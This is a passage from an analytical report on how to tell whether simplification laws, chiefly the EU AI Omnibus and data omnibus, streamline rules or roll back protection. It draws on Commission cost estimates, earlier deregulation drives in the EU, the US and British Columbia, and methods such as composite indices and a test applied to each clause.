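The share also depends on a firm's size. Trebbi and Zhang found that it peaks at around 500 employees, where it is about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. A likely explanation is that many rules exempt small firms, while very large ones spread the fixed cost of a compliance department over more staff. If so, a low share reflects less stringent rules for the smallest firms but not for the largest, which face the full rules and meet them at a lower cost per employee.

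The finding gives some support to the AI Omnibus's relief for small mid-caps, which can have up to 749 employees and so include firms at the peak. But the data cover all US regulation and end in 2014, long before any AI law. The index also leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, whom small firms probably rely on more than large firms do. A heavy burden may be justified, depending on what the spending achieves.

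### Four obstacles, restated for AI

Economists have long tried to measure the stringency of pollution rules by their costs to firms. Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, argue that this is difficult not only because of data collection but also because of four conceptual obstacles: multidimensionality, simultaneity, industrial composition and capital vintage. All four also apply to AI rules.

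Multidimensionality means that a law regulates many things at once. A pollution law, for example, may be strict on air and lax on water. Suppose a legislature cuts the testing duties for credit-scoring software and adds testing duties for software that monitors workers. A company that sells both spends €50,000 less on testing the first and €50,000 more on testing the second. Its total spending is unchanged, but loan applicants have lost protection and workers have gained some. The analyst needs a cost for each duty, because the two changes cancel out in a total or a composite index.

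Simultaneity means that rules affect costs, while costs and the problems that rules address also affect rules. If a scandal over biased hiring software leads one country to adopt strict rules, providers there will spend more on compliance than providers elsewhere. The country may still have more complaints about bias because it had more to begin with, so a simple comparison would make the strict rules look ineffective. In the case of the AI Omnibus, costs affected the rules, since firms' complaints about the cost of complying without standards helped to bring about the delay. Researchers therefore need changes in the rules that are unrelated to the firms they are studying, which is why Trebbi and Zhang used regulators' hiring waves to separate enforcement from requirements.

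Industrial composition matters because some industries cost more to regulate than others. Levinson (2000), in *An Industry-Adjusted Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs*, found that differences in the mix of industries explain much of the difference in compliance costs between US states. An index can correct for this by dividing actual spending by the spending one would predict from the industry mix alone:

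adjusted index = actual spending / spending predicted from the industry mix.

Suppose that across the EU, makers of AI for medical devices spend €20 on compliance per €1,000 of revenue, and makers of AI for video games spend €2. Country A earns 80% of its AI revenue from medical devices and the rest from games, so its predicted spending is €16.40 per €1,000. Country B earns 10% from medical devices and the rest from games, so its predicted spending is €3.80. If firms in A actually spend €16 and firms in B spend €5, the adjusted indices, which divide actual by predicted spending, are 0.98 and 1.32. B appears to apply the AI Act more strictly, although its firms spend less than a third as much per €1,000 of revenue.

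Average spending depends partly on capital vintage, the age of what firms already have in use. Pollution rules often exempt old power plants, so the average varies with how many are still running. The AI Act's exemption for older systems has the same effect. Credit-scoring software that went on sale in November 2027 can be exempt, while a rival product launched in January 2028 has to comply. Average spending will therefore be low at first and rise as providers redesign or replace their exempt products, even if the law does not change. It is safer to track spending only on products launched after the cut-off and to report the share of exempt products separately.

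In *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency*, an earlier version of their paper, Brunel and Levinson proposed basing the measure of stringency on emissions data. AI rules have no obvious equivalent to emissions data, because no instrument records how many loan applicants a program has wrongly turned down.

### Splitting a claimed saving in two

Cost figures are more useful for judging a simplification law if one asks of each claimed saving what firms would stop doing. If they would stop filling in a form, the saving is administrative. If they would stop training staff, testing a product or asking customers for consent, it is substantive, and it may signal a loss of protection. The measure is

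substantive share = savings on substantive duties / all claimed savings.

A share near zero is consistent with the claim that a law only streamlines, but a low share does not rule out a rollback, as the abolished fridge log shows. A high share is a reason to examine the duties concerned, but it does not prove a rollback, because a duty can be expensive without protecting anyone.

Analysts have to work out for themselves which savings are administrative and which are on substantive duties, because officials have an incentive to call every saving administrative. The EU aims to cut recurring administrative costs by €37.5 billion by 2029, and savings on substantive duties do not count towards that target.

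### The AI Omnibus, line by line

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a headline estimate that the AI Omnibus and the data omnibus will together save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) contains the calculations and lists every item as an administrative saving. Four of these items are savings for companies from the AI Omnibus.

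| Measure proposed | Commission's calculation | Claimed saving per year | In the adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| End firms' AI literacy duty | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million | Duty kept but weakened |
| Postpone the high-risk duties | 34% × (€100–500 million + €100 million) | €68–204 million | Adopted, with fixed dates |
| Simpler documentation for small mid-caps | 25% × €8,000 × 1,250 firms | €2.5 million | Adopted |
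| End registration of systems exempt under Article 6(3) | 2.5 hours × €40 × 1,485 firms | €148,500 | Registration kept, form shortened |

Only the last two lines are clearly paperwork, and they account for about €2.6 million of the €429 million maximum, or less than 1%. The substantive share therefore depends almost entirely on the first two lines.

AI literacy accounts for more than half of the maximum. The Commission explained that the average cost per firm would be modest because the duty "relates to staff training" and so costs larger companies more. Training staff is a change in conduct, so the cost is largely substantive. However, the Commission also surveyed firms that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to apply some of the Act's rules early, and 54% said that uncertainty about the duty had caused them extra costs even though they already trained their staff. Some of that money presumably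 went on legal advice and record-keeping, but the Commission did not publish a split, and the €1,000 is its own round estimate. It also counted only firms with ten or more employees, although the duty applied to smaller ones too.

Lawmakers did not adopt this measure as proposed, so the €222.75 million figure does not describe the law now in force. The Commission wanted to replace the firms' duty with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage training. The final text keeps a duty on firms to take measures, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls an "obligation of means". Firms will still save some money, but only the savings from replacing a proper course with a general video indicate a loss of stringency.

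To estimate the saving from the postponement, the Commission took its 2021 estimate of the annual cost of the high-risk duties to providers and assumed that missing standards would raise it by 34%. That percentage also comes from the AI Pact survey. A fifth of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, about 13% expected 50–80%, about 27% expected 20–50%, and the rest gave no figure. The 34% can be reproduced by using 80% for the top group and the midpoints for the other two, and counting the 40% who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would give 57% and a saving of €113–340 million a year. The survey had 44 responses, but these percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered this question. The estimated saving of up to €204 million a year is therefore based on guesses from at most 18 companies.

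On this line, the official calculation also leaves out most of what firms save. During the delay, providers avoid both the extra 34% and the ordinary cost of compliance, which together come to €268–804 million a year on the Commission's figures. Some of that money would have gone to paperwork and some to work on the systems themselves, such as correcting biased training data. Firms that intend to comply later will still have to pay for this work, but providers whose products become exempt may never do so. The official figure therefore omits some spending that would have protected people.

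The Commission overcounted the savings from postponing the duties. Its €5 billion total consists of three years of recurring savings, at up to €1.34 billion a year, plus €1.04 billion in one-off savings. That total includes up to €612 million from the postponement by 2029. But once the duties begin, firms face the same costs as they would have without a delay. The longest delay is 16 months, which saves €272 million at the highest estimate.

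The two paperwork lines have smaller problems. The Commission estimated that the EU has 38,000 small mid-caps, that 41% of them use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the high-risk rules affect a tenth of the developers. Multiplying these numbers gives about 520 affected firms and a saving of about €1 million, but the Commission reports 1,250 firms and €2.5 million.

Most of the registration saving disappeared when lawmakers kept the duty to register and only shortened the entry. If the shorter entry saves each provider 15 minutes, the total saving across the EU is €14,850 a year.

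For public authorities, the Commission estimated that supervising the AI systems now assigned to the AI Office would have taken at least 117 staff across the member states but takes only 55 at EU level, a saving of €3.7 million a year. Fewer supervisors can mean weaker enforcement, unless a central team avoids duplicate work. The Commission expected the Office to cover at least 230 AI systems built on general-purpose models and up to 100 more inside large platforms, as well as hundreds of small ones. Analysts can use these counts to make a first estimate of the Office's staff per system.

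### The data omnibus, line by line

| Measure proposed | Commission's calculation | Claimed saving | What firms would stop doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer cookie banners | Half of 4.1 million websites × €400 | €820 million a year | Asking for consent for some purposes |
| Single reporting point for incidents | Half of 188,800 reports × €440 | €41.5 million a year | Filing the same report several times |
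| Government access to company data only in public emergencies | 20% of €98.5 million a year, 5% of €552.5 million once | €19.7 million a year, €27.6 million once | Supplying data in other cases of exceptional need |
| Cheaper public-sector data for small mid-caps | Not a cost of compliance | €4.75–19 million a year | Paying the full fee |
| No separate company for data intermediaries | 150 firms × €40,000 a year, × €2,125 once | €6 million a year, €0.3 million once | Keeping the service in its own legal entity |
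| Lighter rules for older contracts on custom-made cloud services | 100,000 contracts × €10,160 | €1,016 million once | Renegotiating contracts so that customers can switch |

The single reporting point is the clearest simplification, but its saving is uncertain. The €41.5 million estimate assumes that firms report every incident, and an alternative assumption in the same table gives only €294,800. The fee reduction for small mid-caps is a transfer, because the public bodies that supply the data lose whatever the companies save.

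Cookie banners account for 90% of the recurring savings. The Commission calculated the cost of €400 a year per website by adjusting a 2014 estimate of €900 over three years for inflation. Small firms reported yearly costs from €100 to €2,000, and a business association put the cost for a mid-sized publisher at €100,000–500,000. The assumption that half of websites would drop their banner is weaker. It is based on about 60% of cookies no longer needing consent, but a website needs a banner if even one of its cookies requires consent. A news site with six cookies for statistics and security and four for advertising would still need its banner. Every ten percentage points of error in the assumed share of websites changes the estimated saving by €164 million a year.

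The saving from fewer cookie banners is partly administrative and partly a reduction in protection, because the banner is a form that users fill in but their consent is the protection itself. The Commission cites an industry study in which 54% of users accept all cookies and 26% reject all of them, often at random. Consent offers little protection to people who click without reading, so they lose little from fewer banners. But someone who deliberately refuses all cookies would lose the right to refuse audience measurement by a news site. The size of that loss depends on how harmless the exempt purposes are.

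The negotiations may still change that list. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), the member states' October text also exempts cookies that measure contextual advertising, which could increase both the saving and the loss of control. The text would also let a website ask again four months after a refusal, instead of the six the Commission proposed. Parliament had no position by late October. The Commission's total assumes the measures apply from early 2027, and each year of delay would reduce it by about €900 million.

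The largest one-off saving comes from cloud contracts. The Data Act, an EU law on access to data and on cloud services, makes it easier for customers to change provider. The Commission proposed to exempt many custom-made services from most of the switching rules if their contracts were signed before 12 September 2025, but to keep the limits on switching charges. Providers would save the cost of renegotiating contracts to remove obstacles to switching, so the saving comes from relaxing a substantive requirement. A customer with a custom-made payroll system may have to keep its old terms, and the calculation omits the cost to that customer. The Commission estimated that similar relief for small providers would save €588 million, but left this out of the total to avoid double counting.

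Firms would save money because public bodies would receive less data, so narrowing government access is a carve-out. The 20% and 5% figures are the Commission's own assumptions. The Commission argues that statistical offices can use a different EU regulation instead, which would reduce the loss of data. The requirement for data intermediaries to set up a separate company is also substantive, because it keeps a firm that brokers other companies' data from mixing that work with its own business.

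The Commission gave no estimate for the most disputed changes, its GDPR amendments, because it lacked the precise data to support one. These amendments include a higher threshold for reporting data breaches and an exemption from privacy notices for businesses such as hairdressers and bakers. A substantive share for the data omnibus would therefore leave out the changes that worry privacy groups most. An analyst should list them next to the total and mark their size as unknown.

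### When cheaper compliance is harmless

A firm's compliance costs can fall because its tools improve. Suppose documenting and testing a high-risk system costs a provider €30,000 in 2026, and lawmakers then relax the duty. By 2029 the provider spends €18,000, partly because software now drafts much of the documentation from its code and test results. Separating the two causes requires estimating what the old duty would cost with the new tools. If it would cost €22,000, the tools saved €8,000 and the weaker rule saved €4,000. Only the €4,000 bears on stringency, and only the part of it that paid for testing, rather than documentation, is a substantive reduction.

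Firms that hope for relief have a reason to report high costs, and nearly half of the AI Pact respondents had more than 750 employees. Payroll data like those Trebbi and Zhang used are less open to this bias, because companies do not fill in employment surveys to influence a particular law. Similar EU data on the wages of people who work on AI compliance, collected from 2027 onwards, would help check the Commission's estimates.

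These calculations seldom include the benefits of rules. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the Commission's savings estimate as "overly simplistic" and one-sided. The European Commission acknowledged that postponing the high-risk duties could delay benefits for fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate without quantifying it. It did quantify a benefit of its own proposal, valuing the time that 50 million internet users would save on cookie banners at about €500 million a year. The Commission's text, however, refers to 200 million users, which would make the value about €2 billion. Time savings are easier to value in money than rights are, so the imbalance need not reflect bad faith.

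A saving can still be compared with the amount of harm that would outweigh it. The Commission attributed a cost of €1,000 per firm to the AI literacy duty. Suppose that wrongly rejecting a job applicant because of a misread AI score does €5,000 of damage. Dropping the duty would then cost society more than it saved if it led to more than one extra wrongful rejection a year for every five firms. Inspectors could test for such an increase by comparing the decisions of trained and untrained recruiters on the same applications.

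## What earlier simplification drives did to protection

Governments were promising to simplify rules without reducing protection long before the AI Omnibus. The best-documented cases are EU environmental law since 1992, two US presidential orders that make agencies remove old rules when they issue new ones, and a campaign in British Columbia that nearly halved the province's number of regulatory requirements. Researchers counted something different in each case, and their results depend heavily on what they counted.

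### EU environmental law: more demands than cuts

From 1992, several governments and the European Commission drew up lists of EU laws they wanted to cut or simplify, and environmental laws featured prominently. *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?* (Gravey and Jordan, 2016) examines what happened to the 19 environmental directives and regulations that had appeared on one of these lists and that lawmakers had reformed at least once by 2014. Including all their earlier and later versions, these came to 47 reforms and 75 legal texts, on subjects such as bathing water, waste and industrial accidents.

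Gravey and Jordan compared each version of a law with its predecessor and coded the result as expansion, dismantling or no change. They did this for the law as a whole, the number of instruments in it (such as pollution limits and reporting duties), and each instrument's scope and setting (how strict it was).

Lawmakers weakened 16 of the 19 laws in at least one reform, but dismantling was the least common of the three outcomes. Its rate was highest for the number of instruments, at 12%, and lower for scope and settings. A critic could use these data to report that lawmakers weakened 84% of the laws they targeted, while a defender could use them to report that at least 88% of outcomes were not dismantling. The two figures differ so much because a law with thirty instruments counts as weakened if it loses one.

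Dismantling was rarer still in the 18 reforms that did not follow an open call for cuts, at 6% for the number of instruments and 2% for scope. The calls may have had some effect, although governments may also have listed laws that were already due to be cut back. In one of the boldest demands, the British list of 1992 asked for the complete repeal of the directive on shellfish waters, but the directive's 2006 reform involved no dismantling.

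Gravey and Jordan gave every change the same value, so their coding cannot measure whether a revision made people safer. The 2006 version of the Bathing Water Directive, for example, dropped 26 instruments, including limits on pH and phenols, and added ten. Swimmers may be safer with ten well-chosen limits than with 26 poorly chosen ones. Gravey and Jordan did not code environmental results or enforcement either. Their sample consists of laws under attack, so the rate of dismantling across all EU environmental law was probably lower, but their figures omit cuts made through weaker enforcement.

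In their later study of strategies, Gravey and Jordan asked why so many demands for cuts failed. They coded documents from 1992 to 2016 and interviewed 17 people from EU institutions, governments, business and environmental groups. In the 1990s the demands were mostly symbolic. From the 2000s governments and the Commission pursued cuts more seriously but usually could not win a majority. The Commission missed its target of cutting the number of existing policies by 25% by 2005. When it reviewed the directives protecting birds and habitats, more than 500,000 people sided with the environmental groups defending them, and in December 2016 it declared both directives fit for purpose. Interviewees may exaggerate how determined their opponents were, but the targets and votes are on record.

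The Commission's work programme for 2015 contained 23 new proposals, compared with an average of about 150 a year under the previous president, and the Commission set out to withdraw 80 pending ones. A researcher who compares old and new versions of laws will miss this cutback, because a proposal that never becomes law leaves no new version to compare.

The choice of baseline can reverse a finding. *New policy dynamics in more uncertain times?* (Gravey and Jordan, 2021) describes two studies of EU air-quality law. Steinebach and Knill compared each of 20 instruments with its earlier versions and found almost continuous expansion from 1980 to 2014. Gravey and Moore compared four directives with the World Health Organization's guidelines and found a sharp fall in ambition after 2002. Both findings were right because the limits had become stricter, but the guidelines had tightened faster as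 evidence on the harm from air pollution accumulated. An AI rule with a fixed testing requirement could fall behind in the same way if systems became more dangerous.

### Cuts outside the legislation

Many EU laws let the Commission set the numbers. It is as if parliament required restaurants to keep meat cold but let a ministry set the temperature. The ministry could then raise the limit from 5 °C to 8 °C without amending the law.

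Pollex and Lenschow (2020), in *Many faces of dismantling*, looked for policy dismantling in two EU policies, the binding ecodesign requirements for products and the ecolabel that guides consumers. They found none in the legislation, in either density or intensity. But in the implementing measures for three important groups of electronic equipment, they found that the Commission had used its powers to change the settings and ease the pressure on producers. They call this "policy dismantling in disguise". The study shows that this happens, but three product groups are too few to show how often.

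The ecolabel also shows that findings depend heavily on how detailed the coding is. Gravey and Jordan recorded dismantling in the legislation itself, partly because the 2010 version dropped trade unions from the groups to be consulted. Pollex and Lenschow used broader categories and found no dismantling there.

Lenschow, Burns and Zito (2020) reviewed this literature in *Dismantling, disintegration or continuing stealthy integration in European Union environmental policy?* and called the evidence mixed. One study they describe, by Knill, Steinebach and Fernández-i-Marín, compared the European Commission's public statements with its proposals and enforcement. The Commission kept up its environmental rhetoric in the 2000s, but its policies became less ambitious from 2009, and after 2010 it took significantly less legal action against member states for breaking EU law. The drop in legal action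 could reflect better compliance, so it is only a warning sign. Lenschow and colleagues concluded that only a fine-grained analysis that includes implementing measures and enforcement can detect the subtler changes.

### Two rules out for every new one

In 2017 President Trump ordered US agencies to identify at least two existing rules to eliminate for every new one. By 2020 the White House claimed seven or eight deregulatory actions for each new rule, and the president's campaign claimed 22 on its website.

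Coglianese, Sarin and Shapiro (2020), in *Deregulatory Deceptions*, checked these claims against the regulatory agenda, in which agencies list their planned and completed rules twice a year. They counted 1,969 actions that executive agencies had completed, according to the editions from autumn 2017 to spring 2020. They left out withdrawn plans, because dropping a plan does not change anyone's costs, and independent agencies, because the president does not directly control them. The administration had labelled 492 of the actions deregulatory and 87 regulatory. The other 1,390 had labels such as "exempt" or "other".

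| What one compares | Deregulatory actions | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions with either label | 492 | 87 labelled regulatory | 5.7 to 1 |
| Significant actions only | 162 | 76 labelled regulatory | 2.1 to 1 |
| Economically significant actions only | 42 | 38 labelled regulatory | 1.1 to 1 |
| All significant actions, whatever the label | 162 | 333 others | 0.5 to 1 |

"Significant" actions are those important enough for White House review, and "economically significant" ones are expected to have an annual effect of more than $100 million. The official ratio was much higher than any of these because it counted deregulatory actions of any size, including repeals of guidance, delays and withdrawn proposals, but only significant new rules. Coglianese had earlier likened this to removing 22 Peter Rabbit books from a shelf for every *War and Peace* added.

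The last row of the table does not establish that the administration took many more significant regulatory actions than deregulatory ones, although Coglianese and colleagues read it that way. Some of the 333 actions, such as rules on Medicare spending, only move public money, and the data do not show how many of the rest added burdens. If the labels are otherwise correct, the true ratio for significant actions is between 0.5 and 2.1.

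The president also claimed to have removed nearly 25,000 pages of regulations, but the federal code was 931 pages longer in 2019 than in 2016. The clearest real change was a drop in new rules. The government issued an average of 3,204 a year from 2017 to 2019, 12% fewer than in the first three years of the Obama administration.

*The Deregulation Deception* (Coglianese, Sarin and Shapiro, 2021), a later article covering all four years, argues that politicians can win credit for dramatic deregulation with modest changes. That would be close to the symbolic strategy in the typology of policy dismantling, except that some of the cuts were real.

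These figures are a poor measure of lost protection. Repealing accident-prevention rules for chemical plants would count as one deregulatory action, and so would correcting an outdated form. Coglianese and colleagues thought it too early to assess the overall effects, and many of the largest repeals were still before the courts. Their study is strong evidence that the administration overstated its deregulation, but it cannot show that the public stayed equally safe.

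### Ten rules out for every new one

A new order in 2025 raised the requirement to ten. The White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reported in *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* that agencies took 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones in the first eight months, a ratio of 129 to 1. OIRA put the savings at $211.8 billion.

The definitions are again unequal. A new rule counts only if it is significant and imposes costs, while any final action that saves money counts as deregulatory. An agency that created fifty minor duties and withdrew ten letters would be credited with ten deregulatory actions and no new rules. OIRA defends the broad definition as an incentive for agencies to remove unnecessary burdens of any size. That is a reasonable aim for a management target, but the definition makes the ratio useless as a measure of net change.

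Supporters of deregulation have been sceptical too. In *Deregulation's year-end illusion* (2025), the Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomes the freeze on new rules but warns that the number of rules can fall while the government steers business more heavily through tariffs, subsidies and contract conditions.

*Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), a check by George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, found that 428 of the 646 actions concerned guidance, letters and internal papers, and only 218 changed the federal code. Most of those 218 removed obsolete text. The Department of Agriculture, for instance, took credit for deleting tobacco rules for programmes that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. Deleting such a rule cannot reduce protection, but it also saves firms almost nothing, so it counts as neither streamlining nor rollback.

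The Treasury accounts for 61% of the claimed savings, but analysts disagree about the source of the department's share. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes its 118 actions as mainly tax notices that declared old guidance obsolete. The Competitive Enterprise Institute attributes about $129 billion to a single change that freed certain US businesses from reporting their owners to the Treasury's financial-crime unit. Removing guidance on a repealed tax harms nobody, but ending ownership reports could weaken protection because investigators may use them to trace laundered money. Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement from the accounts because OIRA did not publish a cost worksheet for each action.

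The total also depends on how long the cuts last. According to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, the calculation generally treats actions as permanent. At the 7% discount rate OIRA uses, $211.8 billion in present value corresponds to about $14.8 billion a year forever. If a later president reversed all the actions after four years, the savings would be worth about $50 billion. American Action Forum's *2025* (2026) independently tallied $129.7 billion for calendar year 2025, most of it from two actions.

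As in Trump's first term, the issuing of new rules did slow. The number of economically significant final rules fell from 129 in 2024 to 43 in 2025. Part of that fall is normal, since presidents rush out rules before they leave office, but the Biden and Obama administrations issued 70 and 54 in their first years.

Trump's second term may yet go further than his first. The Environmental Protection Agency has repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which supported emission rules for cars and power plants, and claims savings of more than $1.3 trillion. Shapiro told Bloomberg Law that the repeal would be very significant for the economy and the environment if it held up in court (*Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises*). A tally of actions counts the repeal as one. The administration's 2026 plan targets 702 rules (Revell 2026, *Trump admin maps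 out sweeping rollback of regulations*).

Government Executive's *Experts say Trump inflated his deregulation numbers* (2026) reports that agencies are also repealing some rules without the usual public consultation by using an exception for "good cause". This makes lost protection harder to measure, because an agency's published replies to objections are often a good record of the protections a repeal removes.

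### British Columbia: what fell by half

In 2001, British Columbia promised to cut its regulatory burden by a third within three years. Officials had to remove two requirements for each new one. The province counted every action someone had to take to use a government service, do business or meet a legal duty, whether the requirement came from a statute, a regulation, a policy or a form. This definition is much broader than the one the US orders used for new rules. Because the province had a fixed starting count, it could express the cut as a percentage.

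Laura Jones, who co-wrote the paper on regulatory budgets discussed earlier, told Canadian parliamentarians that the count started at about 380,000, according to openparliament.ca. The Government of British Columbia's *Regulatory Reform* reports that it had fallen by 41.3% by the end of 2006. The count fell only 5.9% after June 2004, so most of the reduction came by then. Jones and McLaughlin put the total reduction since 2001 at close to 50%.

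They also give each kind of requirement's share of the count in 2001 and 2007. Together with the 41.3% fall, these shares show roughly how much each kind shrank.

| Where the requirement stood | Share in 2001 | Share in 2007 | Approximate change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | 17% | 23% | −21% |
| Regulations | 29% | 34% | −31% |
| Policies, guidance and forms | 53% | 43% | −52% |

Officials cut guidance and forms far more heavily than statutes, probably because statutes are harder to change. Shrinking a permit form from forty fields to ten removes thirty requirements, but the permit's conditions may be as strict as before, so halving the number of requirements does not necessarily halve protection. However, regulations also shrank by almost a third, and the totals do not show whether those cuts removed duplicate paperwork or safety duties such as inspecting scaffolding.

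According to the Government of British Columbia's *Regulatory Reform Policy*, the province aimed to cut requirements without compromising health, safety or the environment. Jones, an advocate of the reform, testified that officials were very good at protecting health and safety outcomes, but this testimony is not a measurement. *Regulation and Economic Growth*, the evaluation by McLaughlin and Coffey on which Jones and McLaughlin rely, examined the effect on the economy and concluded that growth had improved. That finding does not show whether workplaces became safer or more dangerous.

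Evidence on protection would have to come from outcomes such as injuries. A researcher could compare injury rates in British Columbia and other provinces before and after 2001, industry by industry. If the cuts had made work more dangerous, injury rates should have risen most, relative to other provinces, in the industries whose safety regulations were cut most. Such a study would need the province's original inventory to distinguish safety duties from paperwork.

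Even counts of requirements can be hard to compare over time. Government of British Columbia's *Better Regulations for British Columbians* gives a baseline of 197,242 requirements in 2004 and about 172,000 in March 2025, a fall of 13%. An older government statement, *Message From Rick Thorpe*, reported that the province had removed 156,891 requirements, or 41.06%, which implies that about 225,000 remained in 2006. Because that is more than the 2004 baseline, the current series must use a different count, and joining the two would show a cut that never happened.

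### What the record predicts for AI rules

The European record suggests that final laws cut less than their sponsors first propose, and the AI Omnibus followed this pattern. The Commission wanted to end firms' AI literacy duty and the registration of self-exempted systems, but lawmakers kept both in weaker form. Parliament proposed moving twelve product laws out of the AI Act's direct reach, but only machinery moved. If this pattern holds, the data omnibus should also shrink during negotiations. The member states have already dropped the new definition of personal data, but they have also widened the cookie exemptions, so the pattern may not hold for every provision.

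Pollex and Lenschow's findings are a reason to examine the measures the Commission has yet to write. The Omnibus leaves the Commission to set the AI requirements for machinery, the limits on duties that overlap with product law, and the guidelines on simplified quality management. A researcher who coded only the Omnibus would miss any loosening or tightening in these measures. Once the Commission publishes them, it would be better to code them with the same scheme as the law and read them alongside enforcement figures.

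In the US and European cases, governments also reduced regulation by not introducing new rules. For AI, an analyst should therefore keep a list of announced rules and note which ones the government proposes, withdraws or never mentions again. Withdrawing a proposal does not lower the stringency of existing law, so the analyst should record it separately.

These predictions may fail, mainly because lawmakers amended the AI Act before most of its duties applied. The first Bathing Water Directive dates from 1976 and its replacement from 2006, so a researcher can look for water samples taken under both. For the AI Act, there are no complaints, accidents or test results from a period when the original high-risk duties applied. From December 2027 researchers can compare outcomes before and after the amended duties took effect, but they cannot observe what the 2024 version would have achieved.

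The environmental laws also had defenders. Half a million people answered the Commission's consultation on the bird and habitat directives, which people had lived with for decades. Far fewer people know of the high-risk AI duties, so AI rules may be easier to cut than environmental laws, as Colorado's replacement of its AI law illustrates.

A serious accident could have the opposite effect. Lenschow and colleagues note that the financial crisis, which put environmental policy under pressure, also led the EU to expand its rules on economic governance. Lawmakers also added bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material to the Omnibus while postponing other duties.

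## Adding up the changes: streamlining or rollback

Judging whether the AI Omnibus as a whole is a streamlining or a rollback requires combining its changes, usually by scoring each one and adding up the scores.

### How a composite index works

A composite index combines measurements in different units into one number. The closest model for a stringency score is the Environmental Policy Stringency index, which Botta and Koźluk built for the OECD in 2014. The OECD's *How stringent are environmental policies* (2016) defines stringency as the explicit or implicit cost of behaviour that harms the environment. A higher pollution tax therefore counts as more stringent. So does a larger subsidy for clean energy, because it makes polluting relatively more expensive.

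A 2022 update, *Measuring environmental policy stringency in OECD countries*, covers 40 countries and 13 policy instruments from 1990 to 2020. The OECD records each instrument in its own unit, such as dollars per tonne of CO₂ for a carbon tax, then converts every value to a score from 0 to 6. A country without the instrument gets 0, and the top tenth of the values in use get 6. For most instruments, the OECD assigns scores 1 to 5 by dividing the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles into five equal bands. For example, some countries require a minimum share of electricity from renewable sources. The 10th percentile of these quotas is 2% and the 90th is 17%, so each band is three percentage points wide, and a quota of 10% scores 3.

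Finally, the OECD averages the scores. Market-based policies such as taxes, other rules such as emission limits, and support for clean technology each make up a third of the index. The market-based third contains six instruments, so a carbon tax counts for one eighteenth of the total. Public research spending on clean energy makes up half of the technology-support third, so it counts for one sixth. It has three times the weight of the carbon tax because fewer instruments share its group, not because of evidence that it does three times as much for the climate.

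The OECD checked the index by comparing its country rankings with other measures. The 2016 version had a rank correlation of 0.50 with a World Economic Forum survey of executives, 0.50 with energy prices, 0.45 with another index of climate laws and −0.59 with the share of waste that goes to landfill. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. These figures suggest that the measures partly capture the same thing, but many countries still rank differently in the index and the executive survey.

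The OECD also found that other weights changed the country rankings only a little, as one would expect if countries with strict emission limits also tend to have high pollution taxes. Weights matter more when instruments move in opposite directions, as they did after 2011, when governments cut their support for clean technology but kept tightening taxes and limits. The full index then dipped for some years, while a version without technology support kept rising. Whether environmental policy in the OECD became stricter in those years therefore depends on whether subsidies count as stringency.

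### How weights decide the result

The AI Omnibus is hard to score with an index because some of its changes lower stringency and others raise it. As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst scores the change to the high-risk duties at −0.3 and the change to the prohibitions at +0.2.

| Weight of high-risk duties | Weight of prohibitions | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −0.15 + 0.10 | −0.05 |
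| 40% | 60% | −0.12 + 0.12 | 0 |
| 30% | 70% | −0.09 + 0.14 | +0.05 |

With equal weights the law is a slight rollback, and with weights of 30 and 70, the heavier on prohibitions, it is a slight tightening. Either choice is defensible, since equal weights avoid favouring one part of the law and the heavier weight on prohibitions reflects the view that the law should above all stop the worst practices.

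An analyst who has to publish one number can do better by publishing the weight at which the sign changes:

break-even weight = gain / (gain + loss) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%.

The law is then a rollback for anyone who gives the high-risk duties more than 40% of the weight. From this break-even weight, readers can see which value judgement decides the result and make it themselves. The break-even weight is only as reliable as the two scores, and it would rise to 50% if the loss were 0.2 instead of 0.3.

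The scores are also harder to justify than the OECD's. For each instrument, the OECD could compare dozens of countries over three decades to decide what counts as high. No such set of cases exists for replacing "ensure" with "support" in a literacy duty, so a score of −0.3 would be one person's impression. Brunel and Levinson's problem of multidimensionality also remains, because a total doesn't show who gained and who lost.

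A table that gives each change its own verdict is therefore safer than a single score. It is less convenient, and an author can still manipulate it by choosing which changes to list. But readers can check each verdict separately, and a mistake in one does not affect the others.

### A test for each clause

For each clause, the analyst compares the new rule with the old one and asks five questions:

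1. Does it guard against the same hazard, and demand as much?
2. Does it protect the same people?
3. Does it apply from the same date?
4. Do the authorities have the same means of checking compliance?
5. Do offenders face the same sanction?

If any answer is no and the new rule protects people less, the analyst checks whether an equivalent rule is already in force or has only been promised. A clause is *neutral* if all five answers are yes or if a rule in force fills the gap. It is *looser* if the new rule protects people less on some point and nothing in force makes up for it, and *tighter* if it protects them more on some point and less on none that matters. It is *undecided* if the replacement has only been promised, or if people gain protection from one hazard and lose it from another.

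In the restaurant example, accepting sensor readings counts as neutral and abolishing the log counts as looser. If the government deletes the temperature limit and says next year's hygiene law will set a new one, the change counts as undecided until the text of that law is available.

Both critics and defenders of a simplification will object to marking a promised replacement as undecided. Critics can argue that a deleted duty protects nobody today. This argument is strong if the old duty already applied, and the analyst should then mark the clause as looser until the replacement arrives. It is weaker for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which had not begun to apply when lawmakers changed them. Defenders can argue that the law obliges the Commission to write the replacement, but an analyst cannot compare the old rule with a replacement that has not been written.

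The test gives the direction of a change but not its size, so a shorter form and a 16-month delay can both count as looser. Where the data allow, the measures for wording, scope, time and enforcement have to supply the size.

### Three baselines

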